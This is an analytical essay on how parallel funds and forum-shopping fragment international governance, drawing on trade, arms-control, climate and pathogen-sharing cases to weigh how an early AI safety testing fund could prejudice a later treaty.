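# Parallel funds, forum-shopping and the fragmentation of international AI governance

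## Parallel institutions, treaty bodies and forum-shopping

States that want to act together usually negotiate a treaty, and treaties are slow. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*). While talks continue, or after they stall, some of the states often set up a smaller arrangement outside them, such as a fund or an agreement among willing states. This arrangement may do useful work for a few years and then give way to the treaty, or it may stay, take in money that the treaty's institutions would have needed, and settle questions that other states expected to settle later.

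A dozen governments that want a fund for AI safety testing, or a body that inspects the most capable models, can set one up now or wait for a wider agreement that may come in five years or never. If they go ahead, they should mainly consider what their body will decide before anyone else has a say, how it will connect to wider talks if those begin, and when it will end and who will then get its money and unfinished projects.

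### The basic terms

A treaty body is the forum in which the parties to a treaty, or the states negotiating one, take decisions together. The Conference of the Parties to the UN climate convention is one. (Human rights lawyers use the phrase for something narrower, the expert committees that monitor a treaty.)

A parallel institution is a fund, organisation or agreement that states create outside a treaty body to deal with a matter that the body covers or may later cover. The ban on anti-personnel landmines began this way. In the mid-1990s, the only treaty regulating landmines was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its rules were weak and its review conferences barely improved them, so the states that wanted a ban negotiated one separately and signed it in December 1997 (Morse and Keohane, 2014, *Contested multilateralism*). The definition includes matters that a treaty body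 may later cover because early AI institutions will often exist before any treaty body in their area.

Prejudice here has its legal meaning of narrowing or tilting the choices open to a later agreement, in law or in practice, whether or not anyone intends it. When trade negotiators took up property rights in plants in the late 1980s, plant breeders had already spent decades writing their own form of protection into national and international law. Raustiala and Victor show in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) that the new agreement left room for this protection.

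Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a body whose charter lists models by name will soon be supervising old ones. Anthropic's Mythos was an example of frontier AI in the spring of 2026. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April dialogue on AI governance whose participants cited Mythos as a reminder of how far voluntary frameworks depend on continued information sharing.

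### Overlap without rank

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions on one issue with no agreed hierarchy among them. Raustiala and Victor developed the idea by studying seeds, genes and plant extracts. They counted five international arrangements that affect who may own these: a convention on plant breeders' rights, the agreements of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a network of crop research centres with gene banks, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, and the Convention on Biological Diversity. No single negotiation produced the set. The same government can take different positions in different forums. The biodiversity convention and the WTO had broadly the same members, but their rules on who profits from a plant conflicted because environment ministries dominated the first forum and trade ministries the second.

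International law does not rank the two treaties. Lawyers have doctrines for such conflicts, such as preferring the later or more specific treaty, but Raustiala and Victor find them vague enough in application to leave much open to dispute. Alter and Meunier, in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), add a political reason why the ambiguity lasts. States clear it up when they want the same thing, but when they disagree, some block clarification and each country follows the reading it prefers.

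A later and wider treaty will therefore not automatically overrule or absorb an early AI body. If the founders want their body to yield to such a treaty, they have to write that into its founding agreement, and even then the wording may not settle much. Negotiators often add "savings clauses", which are meant to shield one treaty's rules from another's, but lawyers still debate whether these clauses work.

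This wider condition is usually called fragmentation. Cihon and colleagues define it as a patchwork of organisations that work on one issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. They try to use the word neutrally, though they grant that it can sound like a complaint. Tanner and colleagues report that their participants broadly agreed that the growing number of AI instruments is not itself the problem. But some worried about the effort of reconciling overlapping obligations, which they thought falls hardest on small organisations and public bodies.

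### Four ways of shopping for a forum

Forum-shopping means choosing, moving to or creating the forum most likely to give the result one wants. Alter and Meunier use the term only for seeking a single favourable decision, as when a government picks the election monitors it expects to be most lenient, and they use other terms for attempts to change the rules themselves. Cihon and colleagues use it for both. The broader definition is more useful to someone designing an institution, as long as they distinguish between four moves.

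The simplest form of forum-shopping is to choose among existing forums. A government with a trade complaint can often file it under a regional agreement or at the WTO, or decide not to file at all. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that such a government considers the precedent a ruling would set as well as the ruling itself. A WTO precedent affects all of the government's trade relations, and other members can use it against the government that won it. The forum where a government is most likely to win a case may therefore be the wrong choice.

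Moving an issue from one forum to another is more ambitious. Morse and Keohane call this regime shifting, a term they take from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, and their main example is patents. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) was the natural forum, but each country had one vote there and developing countries wanted lower standards for themselves. The United States and its allies took the subject to the world trade talks that opened in 1986, where access to rich countries' markets was also under negotiation. The opening declaration promised that work on intellectual property would proceed "without prejudice to other complementary initiatives" such as WIPO's. Developing countries expected to discuss mostly counterfeit goods. Instead, the talks produced TRIPS in 1994, which set minimum standards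 for every WTO member and came with a dispute procedure to enforce them. Despite the declaration's promise, the WTO became the main forum for the issue, and WIPO was soon helping its own members comply with TRIPS.

States can also create a rival institution, which Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. Germany, with Denmark and Spain, thought the International Energy Agency was too attached to fossil fuels to lead on renewable energy. In January 2009, 75 states signed up to a new International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), despite resistance from the International Energy Agency's secretariat and the United States. Four years later, IRENA had well over a hundred signatories, including the United States.

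Morse and Keohane also argue that dissatisfied states turn to a parallel institution only when reform from within is blocked and they have either somewhere else to go or the means to build an alternative. The old institution would normally adapt to keep its position, but it fails to do so when its members do not believe the threat, or when someone with a veto would rather lose influence than accept change.

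The remaining move is to keep several forums going and set them against one another. In its sharpest form, which Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency, states deliberately write a rule in one forum that contradicts a rule in another, knowing that this will force the conflict onto the agenda. Developing countries did this in 1983, when they led the FAO to declare all plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind, just as industrial countries were extending private rights over them. Two rounds of reinterpretation failed to resolve the conflict, and states eventually needed a new treaty to settle it.

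Some actors can use these tactics more effectively than others. The United States has backed most successful moves from one forum to another, according to Cihon and colleagues, although the landmine ban went ahead despite American, Chinese and Russian opposition. Forum-shopping is not always harmful. The International Energy Agency seems to have become more supportive of renewables once it had a competitor. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* offers a general reason why this might happen. Contesting an institution requires sacrifices, so doing it convinces the other side that the dissatisfied states are serious. Cooperation may suffer in the short run but can gain later if the institutions come to terms.

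The vaccine case is harder to judge. A children's vaccine initiative languished inside the World Health Organization (WHO), which announced in 1999 that it would close the initiative. A year later, the initiative's supporters had their own alliance outside the WHO, called GAVI, with money from the Gates Foundation. Morse and Keohane judge GAVI much better than its predecessor at working with industry and civil society. They also conclude that the WHO, although a partner in GAVI, lost much of its authority over vaccine coordination. So a parallel institution can work well and keep the older body as a partner, yet still take over part of its job.

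### How an international trust fund works

GAVI and several other global health organisations exist largely to collect and spend money, and a group of governments in a hurry is likely to set up a fund too. The World Bank calls large international funds of this kind financial intermediary funds. Suppose the dozen governments choose this form for AI safety testing.

Each government contributes money under a contribution agreement, which the glossary in the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* defines as a legally binding document between the contributor and the Bank. The agreement can set conditions for payment. As trustee, the Bank holds and invests the money and pays it out as the governing committee directs.

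The committee decides what to fund. When it approves a project, it creates what the glossary calls a commitment, a financial liability that the fund must meet. A secretariat handles daily business, and implementing agencies, such as UN bodies or development banks, run the projects. The UN's own version has a steering committee, an "administrative agent" in place of the trustee, and "participating organisations" that do the work.

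A trustee has little power over the money it holds. The World Bank (2024) says it has no decision-making authority in these funds. As trustee of the Pandemic Fund, it publishes the fund's accounts (World Bank, 2025), and the standard terms require it to keep separate ledgers and report to the governing board every year on receipts, transfers and balances. Control of a fund therefore depends on who sits on its governing body and how that body votes. States that only receive money, or that are still waiting for a treaty, have only as much say as the founders gave them.

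A trust fund is the easiest parallel institution to create because almost every part of it already exists. The contributors sign agreements with an existing trustee and pay existing agencies to do the work. They don't need consent from states outside the group, and they usually don't need a treaty that parliaments must ratify, though parliaments may still have to approve the money. The UN's Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office uses standard legal agreements to set funds up faster and more cheaply, according to its *Governance and management*. Such funds are therefore common. When Devex, a development news outlet, published *Does the World Bank have too many trust funds?*, the Bank was administering 27 financial intermediary funds and 337 simpler, traditional trust funds.

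Closing a parallel fund is harder than opening one. The MPTF Office's *Standard Administrative Arrangement* (2019), a template for humanitarian funds in single countries, sets no calendar date for the fund's end. The fund ends when all the projects it has paid for are complete, so every new project puts off the end, and the parties can amend even that condition. By then agencies have hired staff and recipients have made plans around the money, and existing commitments still have to be honoured. A contributor that loses faith in the fund can decline to contribute again, but it cannot close the fund alone. The Clean Technology Fund, one of the Climate Investment Funds, adopted its governance rules in November 2008, and its committee was still adding to it in March 2022, when it approved a parallel fund (CTF, 2025).

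### Where AI stands

AI governance has many forums but no general treaty. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compare fifteen international instruments and bodies and cite an earlier inventory of more than a hundred. The fifteen include a Chinese plan for a world organisation, which they interpret as competitive regime creation. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but they class it among the instruments that screen members by shared values.

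The dozen governments first need to understand how an early institution can prejudice a later agreement, because every other choice depends on that. Then they need to decide whether to leave a negotiation or build beside it. The Climate Investment Funds give them a precedent to study, since the founders included a sunset clause, a provision for ending an institution, and nobody ever used it. Next, the governments need to draft the link to the wider talks, the end date, and the transition rules for money, projects and rights already granted. They can use the same points to judge the AI bodies and funds of 2026 and to design any interim arrangement for frontier AI safety.

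## How an early institution can prejudice a later agreement

States negotiating a treaty are free to contradict anything an earlier club decided, but in practice their choices are narrower. By the time talks on an AI treaty open, finance ministries may have committed their money elsewhere, and governments that once needed a deal may be comfortable without one. An early institution can prejudice a later agreement through money, bargaining, precedent, vested interests or expertise. Each leaves different evidence, which a government that suspects prejudice can look for.

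### Diverted money

A finance ministry with a fixed budget for AI safety can spend each dollar only once. If it pays into a parallel fund this year, it may have less for the treaty's own fund later. The diversion rate is the share of money given to the parallel fund that would otherwise have gone to the treaty's fund, and it leads to a simple formula:

new money = contributions × (1 − diversion rate)

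Suppose governments give a parallel fund $400 million and the diversion rate is 0.6. Only $160 million of this (400 × 0.4) is new money, and the other $240 million would have gone to the treaty fund. The parallel fund may spend that $240 million on much the same projects, but its founders now decide how, and other states that would have had a vote in the treaty fund have none.

"New" here means only new to the treaty's subject. Part of the $160 million may have come from a vaccination programme or another aid budget, and the formula does not count that loss.

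The rate is hard to measure because nobody can observe what contributors would have done without the parallel fund. The uncertainty matters because the same $400 million would contain $240 million of new money at a rate of 0.4, but only $80 million at 0.8. Contributors have an incentive to argue for the low rate, and their critics for the high one. AI has no treaty fund yet, so there is no earlier level of giving to compare with.

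Where a treaty fund exists, an analyst can check whether governments that joined the parallel fund cut their payments to the treaty fund while similar governments that did not join kept theirs steady. That pattern is evidence of diversion, and the evidence is stronger when both payments come from the same budget line. Even then, the comparison may overstate the diversion, because governments that join a parallel fund have often already lost faith in the treaty fund and might have cut their payments anyway.

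### A better alternative to agreement

How much a state will give up for a treaty depends on its position if there is no agreement. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) call this position the state's "default" and list a better default among the sources of bargaining power. A club, or parallel institution with limited membership, can improve its members' default.

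Take a group of states that values a treaty at 100 in some common unit. The other states ask it for concessions that would cost it 40. The group would gain 60 by signing and nothing by refusing, so it accepts. Then the group sets up its own club, which is worth 70 to it. Signing on the old terms would still bring 60, but refusing now brings 70, so it refuses. The general rule is:

largest acceptable concession = value of the treaty − value of the best alternative

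The most this group will concede to get the treaty has fallen from 100 to 30. The treaty is still better than the club, worth 100 against 70 before concessions. But if the other states need at least 35 in concessions to sign, the two sides can no longer reach a deal.

This result assumes that the group must choose between the club and the treaty, or that the two serve the same purpose. If the group could sign the treaty and also keep the club's 70, it would have 170 minus its concessions if it signed and 70 if it refused, so it would again be willing to concede up to 100. A club therefore doesn't affect the bargaining if it does something the treaty will not do, but it makes its members less willing to concede if it does the treaty's work for them only.

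A club can also make outsiders worse off. Suppose its members close a market to a state or withdraw aid, which costs the state 20 for as long as it stays out. That state will now sign a treaty that leaves it up to 20 worse off than it was before the club existed. Whether this is useful pressure or coercion depends on the treaty's terms.

One can recognise the bargaining effect when a group rejects terms it had offered or accepted before its club opened, and no election or domestic policy change explains the shift. Dated negotiating drafts are the best evidence. Without them, one can only compare public statements, which are less reliable because governments exaggerate their readiness to walk away whether or not they have a club.

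### Copied votes and seats

Negotiators with a deadline prefer to start from an existing text. If an early institution has voting rules that its members' lawyers know and can defend, anyone who wants different rules has to explain why. Keohane and Victor observe that organisers who build on an existing club avoid starting afresh, but also take over a largely fixed membership and set of expectations. If the dozen governments of the AI testing fund give themselves permanent seats, later negotiators may well discuss adding seats but hardly discuss whether the original ones should be permanent.

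Membership categories can persist after the reasons for them no longer apply. The Kyoto Protocol put industrialised countries on a list, with emission targets and access to carbon markets, and left developing countries off it. Keohane and Victor report that Kazakhstan spent more than a decade trying to join the list so that it could trade. As of 2010 the other parties had not let it, even though it was volunteering to limit its emissions, which was the protocol's aim.

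Kyoto was a treaty rather than a parallel institution, so Kazakhstan shows only that categories persist once states have adopted them. There is less direct evidence that treaties copy their voting rules and seat allocations from earlier clubs. A threshold, seat formula or definition that reappears nearly word for word in the treaty draft would suggest copying, although it may simply mean that the first drafters had a good idea. Stronger evidence would be a feature that made sense only for the founders, such as a veto that was harmless among twelve like-minded governments but paralyses a body of a hundred and fifty.

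### Rights and interests that resist change

Governments that act early build institutions to suit themselves. Keohane and Victor argue that these governments later tend to resist fundamental change because reorganising is expensive and the existing arrangement works well enough for them. The European Union, for example, had designed its climate policy around Kyoto's binding targets and emissions trading. By 2010 it found other approaches hard even to imagine, although several large countries wanted them.

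Private interests can make an early institution just as hard to change. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, investors paid for emission cuts in developing countries and received credits they could sell. Studies that Keohane and Victor cite suggest that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real cuts. Governments knew about the problem but found it very hard to fix, and there was strong pressure to issue more credits instead of better ones.

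The Clean Development Mechanism belonged to the treaty system, so parallel institutions are not the only source of entrenchment. They do add a particular grievance, because states that had no say when a parallel institution granted rights must later deal with the people who hold them, as happened with early claims to mine the seabed. A sign of entrenchment is a treaty draft that accumulates exceptions for activities begun before a certain date, especially when the rights holders have lobbied for those exceptions.

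### Control of expertise and standards

An institution that tests AI models for five years will have trained staff, past results and a method that developers have learned to work with. A treaty body that starts later can adopt that method or spend years building another. Adopting it means accepting judgements that look technical but are partly political, such as how dangerous a model has to be to fail the test.

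Climate talks have long relied on an outside expert body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Keohane and Victor note that the "Bali Roadmap", which set the agenda for the Copenhagen climate conference, used the panel's findings on "safe" levels of warming gases. Those findings narrowed the later choices, but because the panel has universal membership, few governments could complain that other countries' experts had decided the matter for them. Governments outside a twelve-member AI testing body could make that complaint.

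Outsiders will notice this prejudice when they have to ask the founders for help to check a technical claim in the talks. In the treaty text, it will appear as a clause that "recognises" existing laboratories or requires tests that only those laboratories can run.

### Patents: from WIPO to the trade talks

The move of intellectual property rules from WIPO to the trade talks, between 1986 and 1994, worked mostly through bargaining. At WIPO, a developing country could vote against higher standards and lose nothing. In the trade talks, countries had to accept or reject the standards and market access as a single package, so a country that refused TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement, would have stayed outside the new WTO. Governments signed the package at Marrakesh on 15 April 1994.

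Computer chips allow an unusually direct comparison of the two forums. In May 1989, while the trade talks were under way, a WIPO conference in Washington adopted a treaty to protect the layout designs of chips. The United States and Japan voted against it, and it never entered into force. TRIPS later incorporated most of its provisions, but dropped the paragraph on compulsory licences, which let others use a design without the owner's consent, and raised the minimum term of protection from eight years to ten. These changes show roughly how much the chip-making countries gained from the change of forum.

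WIPO lost its leading role even though it kept its specialists, so expertise alone evidently does not protect an institution when another forum controls something states want more.

Governments that wanted still higher intellectual property standards also challenged the WTO's central position by turning to regional and bilateral deals. One example is the free trade agreement that the United States and South Korea signed in June 2007, which has its own chapter on the subject. These governments also tried an Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement among willing states, which failed after the European Parliament rejected it in 2012.

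### Pathogens: bilateral deals during the annex talks

The second case is still going on. Vaccine makers need samples of new pathogens or their genetic sequences, and the countries where outbreaks begin have often supplied these without getting vaccines in return. In December 2006 Indonesia, then the country worst affected by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to the WHO's influenza network for this reason. *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals*, an analysis by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, recounts how WHO members then adopted a framework in 2011 that linked the sharing of pandemic influenza viruses to guarantees about the distribution of vaccines and other products. Indonesia was able to force the issue because it could withhold samples that others needed.

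The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to extend that bargain to other pathogens. The World Health Assembly (2025) adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025 but left the bargain to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing that members still had to negotiate. No state can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex.

The United States, which had announced its departure from the WHO that January, takes no part in the talks and has approached countries directly instead. Under the U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), a partner country would commit for 25 years to begin sending samples and related data within five days of an American request. The US government could pass them on to up to ten American companies or other outside bodies. If one of them develops a product "primarily" from the country's samples, the country could buy it for no more than the US government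 pays, subject to available funds and after American needs are met.

Article 4 of the template deals with the annex talks without naming them. Each party affirms that its participation in any multilateral arrangement on access and benefit-sharing "shall not prejudice its compliance with this Agreement". This protects the earlier agreement from the later one, the reverse of what a without-prejudice clause normally does. Under the same article, a country that fails to share samples could lose American health aid.

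Cameroon signed its agreement on 16 December 2025, and it entered into force a month later. The text, which the U.S. State Department published as *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), keeps the template's Article 4 but cuts the term to ten years. Unlike the template, it also says that if Cameroon has too little of a specimen to share with the United States, it must not share that specimen with any other country or outside body, so a multilateral system could not receive it either. If Cameroon ends the agreement, the United States may keep using whatever it has received but must still share any resulting benefits.

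Nigeria signed three days after Cameroon and got an initial term of five years (Premium Times, *Inside Nigeria-U.S. Health Deal*). Public Citizen compared seven signed agreements with the template and found that all of them kept most of its wording. Only three countries improved the section on benefits. By the summer of 2026, at least eleven African countries had signed specimen agreements, and *Malawi, US finalise specimen deal, allay fears* (Mwale, 2026) reported that Malawi signed in August. Wording has clearly been copied from one bilateral deal to the next, but so far not into the annex.

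#### Why countries signed

The terms look poor, but these countries had to weigh them against what they would face if they refused. Early in 2025 the US government shut down its aid agency, USAID. According to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), the closure cut more than $800 million in health aid to seven African countries that later signed health deals. Whatever the motive for the closure, it made going without a deal far worse for them just before they had to bargain. The pressure on Zambia was deliberate. A leaked State Department memo on access to the country's minerals said Washington had to show it was willing to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale".

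The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, used *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) to advise African governments to refuse the specimen terms and respond together. They mostly responded separately, with different results. Kenya signed a health deal but told reporters it had signed no specimen agreement, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*. Zimbabwe withdrew in February 2026 from talks on a $367 million package that its spokesperson called "asymmetrical", according to Semafor's *Africa health chief says ‘huge concerns’ over data security in US deals* (2026).

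In September the United States ended all health aid to Zimbabwe. Zambia had also held out, and in October its health minister announced a revised deal with no specimen clauses, worth $3.6 billion in combined funding from the two governments (Zimba, 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*).

#### Where the annex stands

The annex remained unfinished in early December 2026. In May the negotiators asked for up to another year, according to *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), a WHO release republished by Africa Global Village. In September they discussed which laboratories and sequence databases would belong to the system, and even what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a calm meeting at which members' views moved closer but they did not reach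 consensus. On 13 November members reaffirmed their aim of finishing in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They returned to Geneva for informal consultations in the first week of December (Patnaik, *A Closer Look*, 2026).

The evidence does not support blaming the bilateral deals for the delay. The Assembly put off the annex in May 2025, four months before the American template began to circulate. The subjects that took up the September meeting would have been difficult even without the deals.

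The deals are more likely to affect what the annex can contain. In July 2026 the African countries and their partners in the talks proposed that users of the system register and accept common terms, and that manufacturers sign contracts with the WHO. During a health emergency, manufacturers would set aside 20 per cent of production, half as donations and half at cost. As in the bargaining example, an American company that can get the same samples from its own government without these obligations has a better alternative, and so less reason to accept them. If African countries must send samples to Washington within five days, they also have less to withhold than Indonesia had in 2006.

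Nobody can yet confirm this effect, because there is no final text. The sign to watch for is countries with large drug industries offering less now than they did before December 2025. Some evidence suggests that African bargaining power has not collapsed. All seven countries whose agreements Public Citizen studied belong to the African negotiating group, and more than 80 per cent of that group's members reportedly support the July proposal. Several governments are thus asking in Geneva for a system that contradicts nearly everything they signed with Washington.

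As a partial remedy, Public Citizen suggests that signatories agree to always use an option in the agreements that lets them put sequence data in a public database instead of sending it directly. But in both the template and the Cameroon text, that option applies only "if requested by the U.S. Government", and it doesn't cover physical samples. A common position among the signatories might still help, though they would probably have to demand amendments.

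### Whom fragmentation serves

Both cases seem to fit a wider pattern. In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs argue that fragmentation is only partly an accident, and that it is also how powerful states keep their dominance now that open hierarchy has come to seem illegitimate.

They argue that weaker states struggle to agree on any single issue because there are many of them and they want different things. Weak groups in a national parliament get round this by trading votes, for example by supporting another group on farming in return for support on housing. Such trades need a forum that deals with many issues, and there are few of these when most treaties are narrow.

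Separate forums also allow powerful states to leave, or threaten to leave, any forum that becomes too responsive to other states, a threat that weaker states cannot make. Because the resulting fragmentation looks unplanned, no one is held responsible for it.

Benvenisti and Downs concede that much of the early pattern was accidental, since the postwar institutions arose at different times for different problems. But they point out that the UN Charter provided for the UN's Economic and Social Council to coordinate the specialised agencies, and that the great powers did nothing to make this happen. They also find that weaker states can sometimes resist by strengthening tribunals and secretariats, and by linking agreements so that coalitions can form.

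The pathogen deals fit this account closely because they are narrow, bypass the WHO, and leave disputes to consultation between two very unequal parties. TRIPS fits only in part. The United States and its allies abandoned a forum where developing countries could outvote them, as Benvenisti and Downs would expect. But they moved to a broader forum, where states traded concessions across many issues, and they won there because they could tie patents to market access. Combining issues helps the side with the most to trade, which is not always the weaker one.

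Keohane and Victor defend early institutions without denying that power shapes them. They argue that a patchwork of institutions should be compared with the treaty states could actually have reached, because an ideal treaty will always look better. Kyoto was meant to be comprehensive, but it bound few countries and proved hard to reform. Given that record, they see several uses for smaller arrangements.

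An early institution can test a design before many countries depend on it. In the late 1990s the World Bank's Prototype Carbon Fund began investing in the kind of project that the Clean Development Mechanism would later support. Its experience sped up the writing of the mechanism's rules and, according to Keohane and Victor, "probably" improved later projects. The test gave negotiators something to learn from, but it can hardly have caught every fault, since many of the mechanism's credits turned out to be worthless.

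Small arrangements may also build trust, if each government takes a modest step and makes its next one depend on what the others do. Arms control and trade talks have worked this way. Keohane and Victor admit that climate policy had very few examples by 2010. The closest was the emissions trading system, which the European Union introduced in stages, adjusting the rules at each one.

Keohane and Victor also argue that clubs can put pressure on states that hold out while benefiting from other countries' efforts. After the 1973 convention on pollution from ships took effect, compliance rose sharply because major ports could turn away ships that broke the rules. A climate club could tax imports from countries that do little to cut emissions. Keohane and Victor think such taxes can be legitimate if they serve a real climate purpose, do not discriminate and respect due process. They add that only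 a club could introduce them, since developing countries would veto them in any comprehensive negotiation.

Keohane and Victor think avoiding a veto allows progress, while Benvenisti and Downs see much the same thing as a problem because it avoids weaker states' objections. The difference depends partly on what the holdout is doing. A country that makes no effort to cut emissions still benefits when others cut theirs, so there is a case for making it pay. Zimbabwe's refusal to supply samples is much harder to describe as free-riding.

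Keohane and Victor warn that dispersed institutions can produce chaos and gridlock. In the final version of their article, published in 2011, they saw little reason to expect the patchwork of climate institutions to cut emissions fast enough.

Both accounts predict that powerful states will act early and that some of what they build will last, so neither outcome shows which account is right. The Prototype Carbon Fund does not help much either, because better project rules suited both its investors and everyone else. The accounts make different predictions when a feature of an early institution serves the founders but works badly, or when a wider agreement becomes available on terms that require the founders to give something up. If early institutions are experiments, the founders should drop the feature and accept the wider terms. If they are instruments of dominance, the feature will survive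 despite its bad results, and the founders will look for another forum as outsiders gain influence.

The history of TRIPS gives some support to the second reading. In 2001 developing countries won a WTO declaration that patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health, and the United States continued to seek stronger patent rules in bilateral deals. The timing is weak evidence, though, because the United States had begun making such deals before the declaration.

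The pathogen agreements will provide a cleaner test. The Assembly may adopt an annex in May 2027, and the United States and its partners can amend their agreements at any time by mutual consent. The first term of Nigeria's agreement ends in January 2031, and both governments must agree to renew it. If the United States has by then accepted benefit-sharing closer to the annex, at some cost to its own companies, the early deals will look more like a rough first attempt. If it instead makes aid depend on renewing the old terms, Benvenisti and Downs will have the better explanation.

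## Deciding whether to leave a negotiation or build beside it

Governments that are unhappy with a negotiation have three choices. They can stay and try to change its mandate, draft text or voting rules. They can set up a fund or working arrangement beside it and keep negotiating, so that the two can be joined later. Or they can leave, take the subject elsewhere and ask other states to follow.

### Tests for going outside

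The usual reason for acting outside is harm that continues while the talks go on. The size of that harm is only one part of a rough estimate:

harm prevented = harm per year × share the willing states can prevent × years gained

Suppose a weapon injures 1,000 people a year. By acting alone, the willing states could prevent 30 per cent of these injuries and start five years before a wider treaty, which would prevent 1,500 injuries in that time (1,000 × 0.3 × 5). Suppose also that the wider treaty would prevent 80 per cent, but the outside agreement delays it. Each year of delay then allows 500 more injuries, because the treaty would have prevented 800 and the outside agreement prevents only 300. A three-year delay cancels the gain. Nobody will know these numbers in advance, but urgency alone is a poor basis for the decision. However great the harm, the willing states have no reason to act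 without the others if they can prevent almost none of it.

A slow forum is easy to confuse with a blocked one, since neither produces an agreement. Positions in a slow forum move closer from one session to the next, and leaving loses that progress. A forum is blocked when a state with a veto prefers to have no agreement and further meetings will not change its mind. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which argues for leaving one such forum, asks whether the negotiating states share a purpose, can vote, have a deadline, and let small states and outside organisations participate fully. Governments should also check whether the forum's own rules contain an unused way round the veto.

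Any outside process leaves some states out, but it matters who decides which ones. The landmine talks were open to any state that accepted the aim of a ban, so the absent states had chosen to stay out. In a fund with twelve founding members, the founders decide who may join. Cihon and colleagues also point out that governments have to spread money and staff over many separate forums, and poorer governments may be unable to participate fully.

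Which states are indispensable to an agreement depends on what it is meant to do. A landmine ban can protect people in the countries that accept it even if others refuse. Limits on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, since the companies that build the models and chips are overwhelmingly in those two countries, according to the British think tank Chatham House. The dozen governments' fund for AI safety testing can develop tests without either country's signature, but it needs the companies' cooperation to run them on the most capable models.

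Governments should also consider how easily they could reverse the decision. A working group that meets for two years to compare test methods is easy to end. A treaty or a permanent secretariat is harder to undo, because the treaty creates legal duties and the secretariat creates jobs. Leaving can also weaken the old forum, because the states that leave are usually the ones that were pressing for progress there.

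These tests favour staying when the forum is making slow progress, especially if the indispensable states are still in it. A temporary body beside the talks makes sense when the harm is urgent, the willing states can do something useful on their own, and the forum may still recover. Leaving is justified when a state's veto has blocked several rounds of talks and the willing states can achieve much without that state. Governments that are unsure should take the step that is easier to reverse.

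### Two treaties made outside the conventional weapons forum

States have repeatedly faced this choice in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They adopted it in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols on particular weapons. It now has five protocols and 128 parties. In practice the parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

Staying has sometimes worked. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), points out that the parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before their use became widespread. The most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind by war, dates from 2003.

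#### Landmines

In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to return in just over a year and sign a complete ban on landmines, and more than 120 did. Human Rights Watch attributes this success to a common aim, majority voting, a short deadline and the presence of survivors and campaigners at the talks. But it studied only three processes held outside existing negotiations, all of which produced treaties, so its report cannot show how often leaving a negotiation works.

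By 2025 the treaty had 166 parties, and 31 states had not joined, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined. The treaty's clearest measured effect is that its parties have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

Casualty figures are harder to interpret. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports from the survey's latest edition that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than the year before. The most casualties were in Myanmar, followed by Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. Among countries that have joined, Afghanistan had the most, with almost 500. This pattern is consistent with the ban protecting people mainly where governments accept it, but Myanmar and Syria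 have also been through long wars, and the count includes unexploded shells that the treaty does not cover.

Russia's absence eventually led some members to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the reason, and the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls these the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028. Ukraine is still a party, but it is using and producing mines and has tried to suspend the treaty during the war, which the treaty does not permit. Lebanon recently joined, bringing membership to 162, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

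The ban lasted more than 25 years without Russia, but then some members left because they feared a Russian attack. An agreement that can start without a particular state may later need that state to take part.

#### Cluster munitions

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In 2006, the convention's parties failed to agree on negotiations. Talks opened in Oslo in February 2007, and states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The ban has more than a hundred parties, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine have not joined.

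The parties to the cluster munitions ban have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, nearly 1.5 million munitions that held about 179 million small bombs. The ban has not stopped countries outside it from using these weapons. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's.

This ban later made a wider agreement harder to reach. In 2011 the United States and others tried to negotiate a weaker protocol on cluster munitions in the original forum. It would have covered some of the largest stockpiles, whose owners had rejected the ban, but it prohibited only munitions made before 1980. About fifty states, including many parties to the ban, opposed it because they thought it would make newer cluster munitions look lawful, and the talks collapsed. The protocol would have removed many old weapons, but armies might also have read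 it as permission to use the rest, so blocking it may have been worthwhile.

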